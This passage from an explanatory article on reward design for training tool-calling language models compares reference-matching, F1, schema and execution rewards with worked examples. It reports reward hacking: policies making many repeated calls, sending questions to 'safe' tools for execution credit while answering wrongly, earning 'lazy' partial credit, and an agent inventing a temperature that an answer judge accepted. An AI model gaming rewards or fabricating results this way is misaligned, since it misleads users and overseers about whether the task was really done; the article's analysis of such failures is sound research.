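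Qian and colleagues trained models with GRPO on 4,000 examples, using either partial credit or an all-or-nothing reward, and tested them on the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), a benchmark for tool use. A Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters scored 46.2% when trained with partial credit and 36.7% with the all-or-nothing reward. The corresponding scores were 53.0% and 51.4% for a Qwen model with three billion parameters, and 44.1% and 36.0% for a Llama model with three billion. For the smallest model, one of the largest differences was in recognising that none of the available tools was relevant (56.4% with partial credit and 12.2% without).

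### A correct sequence that loses credit

Sequences A, B and C from the first section look up the weather for a user's next flight. B replaces A's first call, `get_next_flight`, with `list_upcoming_flights` and `pick_earliest`. C calls `get_origin` instead of `get_destination`, so it returns the weather in the wrong city.

With A as the reference, S is 1 + 3 + 2 = 6 and the reward is simply M − 3, leaving out the point for format. If two calls without parameters count as having matching parameter names, the scores are:

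| Sequence | Answer | Tool names | Parameter names | Parameter values | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Right | 1 | 3 | 2 | 3.0 |
| B | Right | 0.4 | 3 | 0 | 0.4 |
| C | Wrong | 0.5 | 3 | 2 | 2.5 |

B needs one more call than A to find the flight, so it passes `API_RESPONSE_1` to `get_destination` where A passes `API_RESPONSE_0`. Both placeholders stand for the same flight, but their text differs, so the program gives B no credit for its parameter values. In a GRPO group of these three rollouts, the advantages are +0.92 for A, −1.39 for B and +0.47 for C. Training would make the correct sequence B less likely and the wrong sequence C more likely.

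The ranking changes if the model waits for each result and writes the actual flight and city into its next call. B's values then match the reference, while C's call contains Oslo instead of Lisbon. B's reward rises to 2.4 and C's falls to 1.5, but B still gets a lower reward than A for an equally good solution.

Qian and colleagues also split longer tasks into single steps, each with the earlier steps as its history. A policy that first calls `list_upcoming_flights` immediately loses credit because the tool name doesn't match the reference. The next training example starts from a history in which `get_next_flight` has already run, so the policy cannot finish the alternative sequence.

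Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *MATCH*, object that the formula can also give credit for arguments under the wrong tool name. C earns two points for passing the right flight to `get_origin`, one for the parameter's name and one for its value. (*ToolSample* (2025) describes the reward as checking parameter names only when the tool name is right, but Qian and colleagues' formula doesn't include that condition.) Liu and colleagues give 0.4 for the right tool, 0.3 more if all the parameter names match, and another 0.3 if the values match too. A call to the wrong tool earns nothing. The reward is the average over the reference calls.

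They trained a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model on Qian and colleagues' 4,000 examples and tested it on API-Bank, a benchmark with 73 tools:

| Reward | Examples selected by difficulty | All examples |
|---|---|---|
| Arguments count only under the right tool | 72.2% | 66.7% |
| Qian and colleagues' reward | 65.3% | 64.3% |
| All or nothing | 64.8% | 60.5% |

The stricter rule improved training, but it doesn't help a valid alternative. With placeholders, A earns 1, B earns 0.47 and C earns 0.67, so C, which is wrong, still scores higher than B, which is correct.

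### Making the comparison less rigid

A program can ignore some differences from the reference that don't affect correctness. *Synthesize and Reward* (Abdelaziz, Munawar and colleagues, 2026) enforces the order of two calls only if one depends on the other. *EnvFactory* (Xu and colleagues) marks the arguments whose values don't matter.

These rules don't help sequence B, which uses tools that the reference lacks, but storing more references might. Xu and colleagues generate several candidate solutions for each task but keep only the best one as the reference. A reward could instead use the closest match among all the valid candidates, as Zuo and colleagues did with known sets of starting materials. It would still miss valid sequences outside the stored set.

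Xu and colleagues argue that neither a reference sequence nor the final state of the database is enough to judge a rollout, so they combine the two:

R = α × sequence match + (1 − α) × end-state match − γ × length penalty

Here α sets the balance between the sequence match and the end-state match, and γ sets the strength of a penalty for unnecessarily long sequences. Suppose α is 0.5, the end-state match is 1 or 0, and neither of two rollouts incurs a length penalty. One rollout books the right flight through an unusual series of tool calls and has a sequence match of 0.5. The other follows the reference more closely, with a sequence match of 0.8, but books the wrong flight. The first receives a reward of 0.25 + 0.5 = 0.75 and the second receives 0.4, whereas sequence matching alone would score the second higher.

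Checking the end state doesn't help when a question only requires reading data. Sequences A, B and C all leave the database unchanged, as would a rollout that made no calls. For the weather question, the reward would therefore rank the three sequences only by their length and their resemblance to the reference.

When Xu and colleagues varied α, accuracy on BFCL peaked at 41.38% with equal weights and was lower with only the sequence match or only the end-state match. This supports combining the two, but it doesn't show how often the combined reward still rejects a valid solution.

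### When extra calls are free

A reward can also fail if it only checks whether the reference calls appear somewhere in the rollout. Dariani, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *One Policy Is Enough*, studied this with chemistry questions that require two to six dependent calls. In one example, the policy must look up a compound's database number and then use it to find the molecular weight. The policy writes one call at a time, reads the real result and continues until it answers or reaches a limit of 16 turns.

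Some of the tools query live services, so the researchers removed 57 of 1,623 training questions whose stored results they could no longer reproduce.

Three measures describe how well a list of calls matches a reference:

- **Recall** is the share of the reference calls that the policy made.
- **Precision** is the share of the policy's calls that match the reference.
- **F1** combines them as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which is high only if both are high.

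If a reference has three calls and the policy makes 18, including those three, recall is 100%, precision is 17% and F1 is 29%.

Dariani and colleagues trained a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model with GRPO for 100 steps, using either recall or F1 as the reward. Both versions required the tool name and the arguments to match. They left out the usual supervised stage so that it wouldn't hide flaws in the reward. The precision, recall and F1 in the results count matching tool names:

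| Measure | Trained on recall | Trained on F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Calls per question (3.15 in the reference) | 18.33 | 3.06 |
| Calls that repeat an earlier one | 49.6% | 1.1% |
| Recall | 98.25% | 89.98% |
| Precision | 19.70% | 94.33% |
| F1 | 32.82% | 92.11% |
| Rollouts that never reach an answer | 97% | 0% |

When recall was the reward, neither making extra calls nor failing to answer could lower the policy's reward. The policy made nearly all the reference calls by making almost six times as many calls as necessary. F1 penalized each unnecessary call, which brought the number of calls close to the reference but lowered recall by about eight points. Two other rewards that included F1 also kept the number of calls close to the reference.

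### Better calls without better answers

In their main experiments, Dariani and colleagues first trained each model to imitate the reference sequences, then used the F1 reward for reinforcement learning. They tested the models on 200 questions. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini compared the final answers with stored ones, and the pass rate is the share it accepted.

| Model | Training | Tool F1 | Answer pass rate |
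|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | Supervised | 93.54 | 65.5% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | Supervised, then reinforcement learning | 95.76 | 68.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Supervised | 94.75 | 69.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Supervised, then reinforcement learning | 95.93 | 64.0% |
| Qwen3-4B | Supervised | 93.41 | 65.5% |
| Qwen3-4B | Supervised, then reinforcement learning | 95.68 | 68.0% |

Reinforcement learning improved tool F1 for all three models, but the Llama model's answers got worse. The arguments and results of its tool calls also matched the reference more often, so the calls don't explain the decline.

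The supervised examples ended with a complete sentence stating the requested quantities, so the first stage taught the model how to report its results. Reinforcement learning then used a reward that did not depend on the answer, so the model was not rewarded for keeping that skill.

With only 200 questions, the Llama model's 5.5-point drop is a difference of 11 answers, and the Qwen-2.5 model's 3-point gain is a difference of six. If the two Llama scores came from separate samples of 200 questions, their difference would have a standard error of 4.7 points. Both scores come from the same questions, so the actual standard error may be smaller. The drop could therefore be partly or wholly due to chance.

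CheMatAgent, an earlier system, provides further evidence that pass rate and tool F1 can diverge. It searches through many possible sequences of calls, using a trained model that scores final answers. With the same Llama model, one version reached a pass rate of 72.3% although its tool F1 was only 90.79.

Dariani and colleagues also tried a reward that gave half its weight to whether the answer contained the exact values in the reference, but this made training less stable. The model reported 92% of the numerical values to within 1%, but only 57% matched exactly. The check often rejected answers because of rounding, the same kind of false negative that affects answer matching in mathematics.

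Training on reference calls can still improve a model's final answers. Qian and colleagues gave their models a web search tool and tested them on Bamboogle, a set of questions that each require several facts and which is scored only on the final answer. Accuracy rose from 20.8% to 44.0% for the Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters, from 52.0% to 60.0% for the one with 3 billion, and from 69.6% to 72.0% for the one with 7 billion. Learning to choose and fill in calls correctly seems to help most when a model starts out bad at it.

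### Imitating the reference directly

If the reward measures resemblance to stored calls, a developer could instead use supervised training on those calls. In the chemistry study, supervised training alone gave a higher tool F1 and pass rate than reinforcement learning alone for all three models. Dariani and colleagues point out that supervised training shows the model every token of the reference, while reinforcement learning reduces the comparison to one number per rollout.

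*SFT or RL for Tool-Calling Agents?* (Laskar, Fu and Bhushan, 2026) made a broader comparison, using three datasets and six Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. When the training and test questions came from the same dataset, supervised training was best in 15 of 18 settings. When they came from different datasets, GRPO was best in 29 of 54 settings and supervised training in 19, but GRPO's average advantage was less than one percentage point.

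Laskar and colleagues used the same scoring function for the reward and the test, and counted a test answer as correct only if it reproduced all the reference calls. A model that found another valid solution would lose credit in both training and testing. So the study shows which method reproduces references better, but not which one solves more tasks.

Qian and colleagues got the opposite result on BFCL. Their seven-billion-parameter model scored 58.4% after reinforcement learning and 36.5% after supervised training on the same 4,000 examples. How a developer does supervised training can account for part of such differences. Laskar and colleagues used LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones fixed. Their four-billion-parameter model scored 88.0% on one dataset with LoRA and 80.4% when they updated all the parameters.

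### Charging for extra calls

F1 is one of several ways to discourage unnecessary calls. If a rollout contains all n reference calls and e extra ones, its F1 is

1 / (1 + e / 2n)

so an extra call costs less when the reference is longer. Acikgoz, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Tool-R0*, instead multiply partial credit by 1 / (1 + 0.25e), which charges the same for an extra call whatever the length of the reference.

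Abdelaziz and colleagues allow some extra calls for free. The budget B is the number of reference calls plus half as many again, rounded up, and a rollout with more than B calls loses

0.15 × 0.5 × (calls − B) / B

from a reward whose maximum is 1.3. The table compares these rules for a task with four reference calls, all of which the policy makes:

| Reward | 4 calls | 6 calls | 16 calls |
|---|---|---|---|
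| Recall | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| F1 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| Acikgoz and colleagues' multiplier | 1 | 0.67 | 0.25 |
| Abdelaziz and colleagues' deduction | 0 | 0 | 0.125 |

Penalising every extra call can discourage useful ones. One of Dariani and colleagues' models wrote a parameter's name with a space instead of an underscore, read the error message and repeated the call correctly. F1 counts the failed attempt as an extra call. It also penalises a rollout that checks a result before acting on it, or a valid sequence that is longer than the reference, so a policy can get a higher reward by skipping checks. Allowing some extra calls without penalty leaves room for useful ones, but also for a few pointless ones.

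Abdelaziz and colleagues compared their budget with two alternatives, no penalty for extra calls and a penalty that starts at the first extra call. They trained a four-billion-parameter Qwen model and used three benchmarks. BFCL's multi-turn tasks require several rounds of calls, τ²-bench simulates conversations with customers, and T-Eval measures separate skills such as planning.

| Charge for extra calls | BFCL multi-turn | τ²-bench | T-Eval |
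|---|---|---|---|
| Only beyond the budget | 29.0 | 28.6 | 78.2 |
| None | 25.0 | 28.5 | 76.5 |
| From the first extra call | 22.4 | 25.5 | 78.6 |

On the first two benchmarks, the strict penalty did worse than no penalty, perhaps because longer tasks need some exploration. The budget did best on both. It still depends on a reference of reasonable length, since an inefficient reference allows the policy more calls without penalty and an unusually short one allows fewer.

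### Paying for more turns

In *A collaborative agent with two lightweight synergistic models*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) describe a system that answers questions about crystal materials. They trained one of its two models to call tools for searching databases, generating structures and predicting properties. They argue that judging a rollout by a fixed outcome is often "sparse or misleading" because materials problems have many valid solution paths. Their 20,000 training questions have no reference answers.

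The reward is a weighted sum of four parts:

| Part | Weight | How to earn it |
|---|---|---|
| Tool turns | 0.10 | 0 for no turns, 0.5 for one, 0.7 for two, 1 for four or more |
| Length of reasoning | 0.30 | tanh(L / 500), where L is the average number of tokens per step |
| Format | 0.25 | Reasoning comes before each call and before the answer |
| Valid calls | 0.35 | The share of calls that pass the checks |

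This reward would not penalize sequence B for differing from a reference, but it also would not penalize sequence C for using the wrong city, because no part of the reward checks the answer.

The bonus for turns is meant to stop the model from answering too early, but it also rewards turns that the task doesn't need. If one database lookup answers a question, repeating the lookup until there are four turns raises the total reward by 0.05 and leaves the share of valid calls unchanged. This small difference determines which rollouts training reinforces when the other parts of the reward are equal. The bonus stops growing at four turns, so it doesn't encourage the endless calling seen in the chemistry study.

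The part of the reward for longer reasoning can add slightly more, with an increase of 0.06 for going from 500 to 1,000 tokens per step. When Qian and colleagues added a reward for longer reasoning to their own reward, BFCL accuracy fell from 46.2% to 33.2% for the smallest Qwen model and from 53.0% to 48.9% for the three-billion-parameter one, but rose slightly, from 44.1% to 45.0%, for the Llama model.

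During Shi and colleagues' training, the average length of a rollout, including its input, grew from about 12,000 to 19,000 tokens. They interpret the growth as deeper reasoning, but the training directly rewards longer reasoning and more turns, so the growth alone isn't evidence of better work. In their tests, general-purpose models gave more accurate answers when they worked with the trained tool-calling model than when they called the tools themselves under a standard prompt. This result supports the training as a whole, but it doesn't show how much the bonus for turns contributed, because the comparison doesn't include a model trained without it.

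## Rewarding tool calls that are well formed and run

A program can check a rollout's tool calls without a reference sequence by comparing each call with the tool's schema and then running it. Sequences A and B from the flight and weather example pass these checks, even though they use different tools. Sequence C, which looks up the weather in the wrong city, passes too, so the reward must also depend on whether the answer is correct.

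TIER, Kulkarni and colleagues' system from the first section, combines all of these checks in one reward. Developers use similar rewards to train models to write database queries and optimisation programs, which, like tool calls, can run without answering the question.

### What TIER rewards

The policy writes a whole sequence of calls in JSON, a common text format for structured data. A program awards up to 10 points and divides the total by 10:

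| Part | Points | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Format | 0 or 1 | The program can read the sequence |
| Tool names | 0 or 1 | Every tool exists |
| Parameters | 0 to 1 | Minus 0.25 for each mismatch with the schemas |
| Types | 0 to 1 | Minus 0.25 for each value of the wrong type |
| Execution | 0 or 1 | Every call runs |
| Answer | 0 or 5 | The final output matches the reference answer |

An unreadable sequence gets no points. A sequence that calls an invented tool loses all three schema points, because the program has no schema to check that tool against.

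The model earns the execution point only if every call succeeds, because later calls often need the results of earlier ones. If the second of five chained calls fails, the last three lack the input they need. Kulkarni and colleagues argue that rewarding the share of successful calls would give credit for work that produced no usable result.

Only the answer part of the reward requires stored data about the solution. Any sequence that fits the schemas, runs and produces the reference answer earns all 10 points, regardless of which tools it uses or their order. If a developer renames a parameter, the program reads the new schema, whereas a stored reference sequence would need rewriting. The points also apply to the whole sequence, so a policy can't earn more by adding calls, which it could do when a PRM's step scores were added up.

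TIER therefore handles tasks with many valid paths to one result, but not tasks with many acceptable results. In the earlier example of a user who wants any morning flight, every valid booking except the stored one would earn only 5 points. In TIER's training, the policy writes all of its calls before any of them run. If it instead saw each result before writing the next call, the execution rule could also penalize good work, because a rollout would lose the execution point even if the policy read the error message and corrected its mistake.

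### Scoring the flight and weather example

Rollout D from the first section calls `get_weather` without a city. Suppose that rollout E calls `find_forecast`, which doesn't exist, and that rollout F leaves out a bracket, so the program can't read it. If the missing city counts as one parameter mismatch, the points are:

| Rollout | Format | Schema | Execution | Answer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
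| A: right answer | 1 | 3 | 1 | 5 | 10 |
| B: right answer, other tools | 1 | 3 | 1 | 5 | 10 |
| C: weather in the wrong city | 1 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 5 |
| D: no city | 1 | 2.75 | 0 | 0 | 3.75 |
| E: invented tool | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| F: unreadable | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In a GRPO group of A, B, C and D, the advantages are +0.99, +0.99, −0.77 and −1.21. The two correct sequences, A and B, get equal credit, whereas B ranked below C in the previous section, where each sequence was compared with a reference sequence.

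TIER differs most from an answer-only reward when no rollout in the group is right:

| Rollout | Advantage with TIER | Advantage with an answer-only reward |
|---|---|---|
| C | +1.27 | 0 |
| D | +0.65 | 0 |
| E | −0.71 | 0 |
| F | −1.21 | 0 |

With TIER, the policy learns from this group to write readable calls to real tools. Training makes C more likely even though its answer is wrong. That can be a useful step, since C differs from A by only one tool name.

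When every rollout's calls run but every answer is wrong, TIER can't help the policy choose among those calls. Suppose one rollout is C, another finds the destination but stops before checking the weather, a third looks up London, and a fourth only asks for the current time. All four earn 5 points, so every advantage is zero. The rollout that found the destination was one call away from the answer, but it gets no more credit than the one that checked the time.

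### Results by number of steps

Kulkarni and colleagues built a benchmark, DepthBench, to test how well models combine tool calls. It has 163 handmade tools that always return the same result for the same input, and 1,710 questions that need between zero and six steps. Zero-step questions can't be answered with any of the available tools. The others may need a simple chain of calls, a call that combines several earlier results, or several calls that use the same result.

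The benchmark has 944 training questions and 766 test questions. No tool appears in both sets, so a model can't succeed by memorising how particular tools work. Each question also comes with unneeded tools that resemble the right ones.

The researchers trained Qwen3-8B, an eight-billion-parameter model, with three different rewards, sampling eight rollouts per question. The answer-only reward required a readable format and a right answer. ToolRL is Qian and colleagues' reward for similarity to a reference sequence. For comparison, the table includes rounded results for untrained models, some of which saw three worked examples in the prompt:

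| Model | 0 steps | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained, answer only | 98.04% | 94.38% | 1.25% | 3.33% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Trained, ToolRL | 92.16% | 90.00% | 14.74% | 17.33% | 24.44% | 0% | 0% |
| Trained, TIER | 98.04% | 99.38% | 97.89% | 100% | 93.33% | 90% | 90% |
| Untrained, no examples | 76% | 49% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Untrained, three examples | 88% | 85% | 72% | 60% | 70% | 58% | 50% |
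| GPT-5, three examples | 98% | 90% | 96% | 97% | 88% | 95% | 60% |

TIER's advantage is too large to be due to chance, but the figures for the longest tasks are imprecise. The percentages for TIER and ToolRL are consistent with a test set of 480 one-step questions and only ten questions each at five and six steps. If so, 90% means nine right answers out of ten, which is compatible with a true accuracy from about 56% to nearly 100%.

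The result doesn't seem to depend on the choice of optimisation algorithm. With the same reward, three variants scored between 93.2% and 98.6% overall, although one reached only 70% at six steps. However, the researchers trained well over 100 model configurations and reported results on what they call a validation set. If they also used that set to choose between configurations, the scores may be somewhat too high.

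### Why the other rewards failed

The answer-only reward probably failed largely because of the starting point. Without examples, the untrained model solved none of the questions with two or more steps. Even if its true success rate was 1%, about 92% of groups of eight attempts would contain no right answer. The same model solved 72% of two-step questions after seeing three worked examples, so it could combine tools but rarely did so without examples. An answer-only reward might have worked much better if the researchers had first trained the model on a few worked examples. TIER worked without them because it let the model learn from failed attempts.

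Kulkarni and colleagues attribute ToolRL's failure to its penalty on valid alternatives, but their own results suggest that this is only part of the explanation. They also trained the model with TIER's format, schema and answer points but without the execution point. This reward never penalises a sequence for differing from a reference, yet accuracy was 14.74% at two steps and 0% at five and six, just as with ToolRL.

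Other studies have had more success with rewards based on reference sequences. In Dariani and colleagues' chemistry experiments, a policy trained with such a reward closely matched the reference sequences on tasks with up to six dependent calls, even without supervised training first. The policy received the result of each call before it generated the next, which may have made the task easier. The DepthBench results are strong evidence for TIER in that setup, but weaker evidence that rewards based on reference sequences fail on long tasks in general.

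### The safe-tool shortcut

The researchers removed parts of the reward to see which ones mattered, keeping the format and answer points in every version:

| Reward | All questions | 1 step | 2 steps | 3 steps | 4 steps | 5 and 6 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Format and answer | 66.15% | 94.38% | 1.25% | 3.33% | 0% | 0% |
| With execution | 63.58% | 87.29% | 12.63% | 6.67% | 2.22% | 0% |
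| With schema | 71.28% | 95.21% | 14.74% | 20.00% | 22.22% | 0% |
| With both | 98.57% | 99.38% | 97.89% | 100% | 93.33% | 90% |

Adding the execution reward on its own lowered overall accuracy. Kulkarni and colleagues read rollouts from the training run and found that the model was sending most questions to a few "safe" tools that reliably ran, so it received the execution reward while giving wrong answers.

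The group of C, D, E and F helps to explain this. Without the schema points, their rewards are 2, 1, 1 and 0, and the advantages are:

| Rollout | With schema points | Without schema points |
|---|---|---|
| C: runs, wrong answer | +1.27 | +1.41 |
| D: real tool, city missing | +0.65 | 0 |
| E: invented tool | −0.71 | 0 |
| F: unreadable | −1.21 | −1.41 |

(The researchers shared out the removed points among the remaining parts. The calculation assumes that those parts kept their proportions.)

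Without schema points, a call with one missing parameter earns no more reward than a call to a tool that doesn't exist. A policy that can't find the right answer can then raise its reward only by writing a call that runs, which is easiest with a tool that has few parameters. Schema points let the policy improve a difficult call one mistake at a time.

The schema points still leave an incentive to make irrelevant calls. A call for the current time earns 5 points even when the time doesn't answer the question. Suppose three rollouts make that call, while the fourth writes sequence A but omits the city from the last call. The rewards are 5, 5, 5 and 3.75, so each irrelevant call gets an advantage of +0.58 and the rollout that tried to answer the question gets −1.73. The 5 points for a right answer can't prevent this, because no rollout in the group has earned them.

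Rewards for well-formed calls that run do help in groups that contain a right answer. Kulkarni and colleagues report that when the answer earned fewer points, the model satisfied the other checks without answering correctly, and training stalled. All of their versions kept the answer reward, which is half of the full total, so the experiments don't show that a policy could learn to combine tools from schema and execution rewards alone.

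### Results on other benchmarks

The researchers also tested models trained on 1,240 DepthBench examples on BFCL, the function-calling benchmark from the previous section:

| Training | Overall | Several rounds of calls | Recognising that no tool fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.31 | 33.38 | 79.08 |
| Supervised | 61.47 | 19.25 | 90.33 |
| Answer only | 66.30 | 34.00 | 83.56 |
| ToolRL | 37.27 | 0.38 | 0.81 |
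| TIER | 68.92 | 39.12 | 87.65 |

TIER came first overall, but its lead over the answer-only reward was 2.6 points, down from 32 on DepthBench. The format of the calls made a bigger difference. When the model wrote its calls as a plain list instead of JSON, the TIER score fell by 5.1 points.

The ToolRL model almost always called a tool, even when none was suitable. But in Qian and colleagues' own experiments, partial credit made their smallest model much better at recognising such cases. The difference suggests that the training examples or other details of the setup contributed to the ToolRL model's overuse of tools.

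NestFUL, another benchmark, tests sequences of tool calls in which some calls use the results of others. It counts a sequence as correct only if it runs and matches the reference exactly, so it can reject valid alternatives. Without examples in the prompt, the TIER model outscored the ToolRL model, 68.4% to 47.6%, even though its training didn't reward exact matches. With three examples, the TIER model reached 75%, compared with 60% for both GPT-4o and the much larger DeepSeek-V3.

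### When the tools can't run

TIER needs tools that a policy can safely call thousands of times during training. Kulkarni and colleagues note that real tools can be slow, charge for each call or have irreversible effects. A policy learning to book hotels needs a simulated booking system, and building one may take more work than writing reference sequences.

The researchers ran into this problem with two larger datasets, ToolACE and xLAM, which describe tools but don't include working versions. They wrote stand-ins that check the parameters and return them unchanged. Because the stand-ins give no real answers, the program had to check correctness by comparing the required parameters with the stored calls, so the reward again depended on a reference sequence.

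Training on 1,240 DepthBench examples gave a BFCL score of 68.92, compared with 64.66 from about 10,000 ToolACE examples and 63.02 from about 60,000 xLAM examples. In xLAM, the stored calls often didn't match the tools' schemas, so a policy could lose reward for following the schema. In ToolACE, most tools appear in at most one question.

### Database queries that answer the wrong question

In text-to-SQL, a model turns a question into a query in SQL, the standard language for databases. Suppose a shop wants to know how many customers ordered something in 2025, and the model writes:

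```
SELECT COUNT(*) FROM orders WHERE year = 2025
```

The query runs, but it counts orders, so it counts a customer who ordered three times as three customers. Comparing the result with the right number usually exposes the mistake, but not if every customer in the test database ordered exactly once. *Human-Level Text-to-SQL via Reinforcement Learning on Verified Data, Without Pipeline Engineering* (2026) identifies this type of coincidence as a source of false positives.

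Ma, Zhuang and colleagues (2025), in *SQL-R1*, tested how much a reward for running contributes. They trained a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model with GRPO on 5,000 complex questions. A query earned 1 point for the right format, 2 for running and 3 for the right result, and lost the same number of points for failing a check. A query that didn't run got 0 for its result. Right results could also earn up to 1.5 points based on length. The researchers then removed one part at a time and measured accuracy on the development questions of BIRD, a common text-to-SQL benchmark:

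| Reward | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 58.2% |
| All parts | 63.1% |
| Without the points for running | 60.7% |
| Without the points for the right result | 62.4% |
| Without the points for length | 61.0% |
| Without the points for format | 60.4% |

Taken at face value, the reward for running matters more than the reward for being right. The totals for a correctly formatted query suggest another explanation:

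| Query | All parts | Without points for running | Without points for the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right result | 6 + length | 4 + length | 3 + length |
| Runs, wrong result | 0 | −2 | 3 |
| Doesn't run | −1 | 1 | −1 |

Without the points for running, a query that fails scores higher than one that runs and returns the wrong result. If no query in a group returns the right result, training would then encourage queries that fail. The 2.4-point drop may come from this effect rather than from the loss of useful feedback.

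Removing the points for the result still leaves an incentive to be right, because only correct results earn points for length. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, so even a small bonus can produce a large advantage when the other rewards in the group are equal. The experiment therefore doesn't show what happens when a policy earns reward only for queries that run. The 0.7-point difference is also only about 11 of BIRD's 1,534 development questions.

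*Boundary-Aware NL2SQL* (2026) found a similar benefit from rewarding valid queries. Even with the main execution reward still in place, removing the reward for valid grammar lowered performance by 3.78%, more than removing any other additional reward.

However, better-formed queries don't always bring better answers. *Reinforcing Code Generation* (Kulkarni and Srikumar, 2025) deducted 100 points for queries that failed to run and gave 1 point for those that ran, plus up to 100 points for partly correct results and another 1,000 for a perfect match. SQLCoder, a seven-billion-parameter model, improved from 31.49% to 49.83% on exact matches, while the share of its queries that failed to run fell from 25.43% to 14.71%. CodeGemma, a model of the same size, also made fewer syntax errors after training, but its exact-match score didn't improve.

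The sizes of these rewards mattered less than they seem to because the researchers compared only two queries per question. In a group of two, GRPO gives the better query an advantage of +1 and the worse one −1, regardless of the gap between their rewards. A useless query that runs, paired with one that fails, therefore gets the same advantage as a perfect query paired with a wrong one.

Other developers give only a little credit to a query that runs but returns the wrong result. *Arctic-Text2SQL-R1* (Yao, Sun and colleagues, 2025) gives such a query 0.1 and a right one 1, while *TRUST-SQL* (Jian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives 0.2 and 1. In GRPO, that credit is small only when another rollout is right. If four rollouts get rewards of 1, 0.1, 0 and 0, the wrong query that runs has an advantage of −0.42. If they get 0.1, 0, 0 and 0, its advantage is +1.73, the same as a right query would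 have if the other three got 0.

Yao and colleagues also found that more detailed rewards made the model "lazy", meaning it earned easy partial credit instead of writing a correct query. *ACE-SQL* (2026) reports a related problem with the component that selects database columns. Rewarding only exactly right selections improved that component by 2.7 points, while partial credit improved it by 0.8 and made the whole system 1.5 points worse than before reinforcement learning.

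Rewards for running also become less useful as models stop making basic mistakes. Jian and colleagues compared ways of having an eight-billion-parameter Qwen model explore an unfamiliar database. In the simplest version, invented tables and columns caused 26.4% of failures. When the model first had to commit to tables and columns it had checked and then test its query, that share fell to 2.8%, but the number of queries with the right columns and the wrong logic rose from 268 to 330. Such queries can still run, so a reward for running doesn't train the model to correct them.

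### Optimisation programs that solve the wrong problem

Optimisation modelling has the same difficulty. A model reads a description of a planning problem, expresses it as mathematics and writes a program that calls a solver to find the best plan.

Suppose a workshop makes chairs, which each take 2 hours and bring a profit of 30, and tables, which each take 4 hours and bring 50. It has 40 hours and can sell at most 8 chairs. The best plan is 8 chairs and 6 tables, for a profit of 540. If the program leaves out the limit on chairs, the solver returns a plan of 20 chairs with a profit of 600. The program runs and the plan is optimal for the problem without the limit, but the workshop can't sell 20 chairs.

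Developers disagree about whether to reward a program that runs but returns a wrong answer. *Learning to Optimize through Solver-Grounded Self-Play* (2026) gives partial credit for code that runs and returns a value, even a wrong one, and 0.1 for code that fails. *PEARL* (2026) requires code to run but gives no reward for that alone. *Learning to Model Optimization Problems from Solver Outcomes* (2026) likewise rewards only the right format and the right outcome.

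In *OR-R1*, Ding, Tan and colleagues (2025) measured the effect of rewarding code that runs. They first trained an eight-billion-parameter Qwen model on 3,000 worked examples, then used reinforcement learning on the questions from eight benchmarks, without their answers. One reward was the share of required headings in the output, and another was 1 if the code called the solver correctly. A third used the most common result among the rollouts for each question in place of a reference answer, and was 1 if the rollout's result matched it.

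| Rewards | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (supervised training only) | 66.0% |
| Format | 66.5% |
| Valid code | 67.2% |
| Majority vote | 68.0% |
| Valid code and majority vote | 69.7% |
| All of them | 70.8% |

The reward for valid code raised average accuracy across eight benchmarks by 1.2 points. The whole gain came from one benchmark of complex linear problems, where accuracy rose from 42.3% to 52.6%. Average accuracy on the other seven barely changed, from 69.4% to 69.3%. Accuracy fell on three of those seven, one of which has only 18 problems, so its drop from 44.4% to 38.9% is a difference of one answer.

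Even the gain on the complex problems is uncertain. When Ding and colleagues repeated the all-rewards training three times, accuracy on that benchmark had a standard deviation of 15 points. The average over all eight benchmarks was 67.7%, 3.1 points below the figure in the table. A difference of one or two points could easily come from variation between training runs.

Combining the rewards gave the best results in the table, but neither the vote nor the check on the code can detect an error that most rollouts share. If five of eight programs leave out the limit on chairs, their answer of 600 wins the vote. All eight programs run, so they all earn the reward for valid code. Training makes the programs that correctly report 540 less likely because they lose the vote.

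## Measuring whether tool calls helped

A policy can call suitable tools, get the right information back and then ignore it. In the flight and weather example, sequence A returns "sunny", but a model that writes its own reply could still tell the user to expect rain. *ToolFailBench* (2026) measured how often 17 models ignored a tool's result. The median rate was 12.24% in finance, where a model may remember a plausible share price, and 0.68% in cybersecurity. *When to Trust Tools?* (2026) examined the wrong answers of four models on four mathematics datasets. For every combination of model and dataset, at least 15% of the errors occurred because the model followed its own reasoning instead of the tool's correct result.

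Rewarding tool calls that run successfully doesn't measure whether they helped. Three other measures test whether the calls gathered enough information, whether the reasoning depends on what they returned, and whether they turned a wrong answer into a right one. None of these measures needs a reference sequence of calls.

### Judging whether the calls gathered enough

Li, Hu and Wang (2025), in *Encouraging Good Processes Without the Need for Good Answers*, split an agent into two models: a planner that makes the tool calls and a summariser that writes the answer from the results. They train only the planner, using Reinforcement Learning with Tool-use Rewards (RLTR).

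A language model reads the question and the planner's rollout, and outputs 1 if the calls are complete or 0 if one is missing. The completeness score is the average of several such outputs, so three 1s out of four give 0.75. The reward is this score minus penalties for incorrect and repeated calls, or −1 if the format is invalid. The repetition penalty is needed because the completeness score only reflects missing calls, so it would not drop for the endless calling seen in the chemistry study.

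The judge does not need an answer key. In one example, a user asks for the temperature difference between Beijing and Shanghai. The agent looks up Beijing, makes up a range of 24–32°C for Shanghai and reports a difference. A model that judged the final answer accepted it, but the completeness judge detected that the agent had never looked up Shanghai.

Li and colleagues labelled 925 rollouts by hand to compare the two kinds of judge. The completeness judge agreed with 74.59% of the labels and the answer judge with 65.30%. They also report F1 scores of 84.64% and 76.17%. If F1 measures how well each judge identified the good rollouts, as it usually does, the numbers behind the percentages are roughly these:

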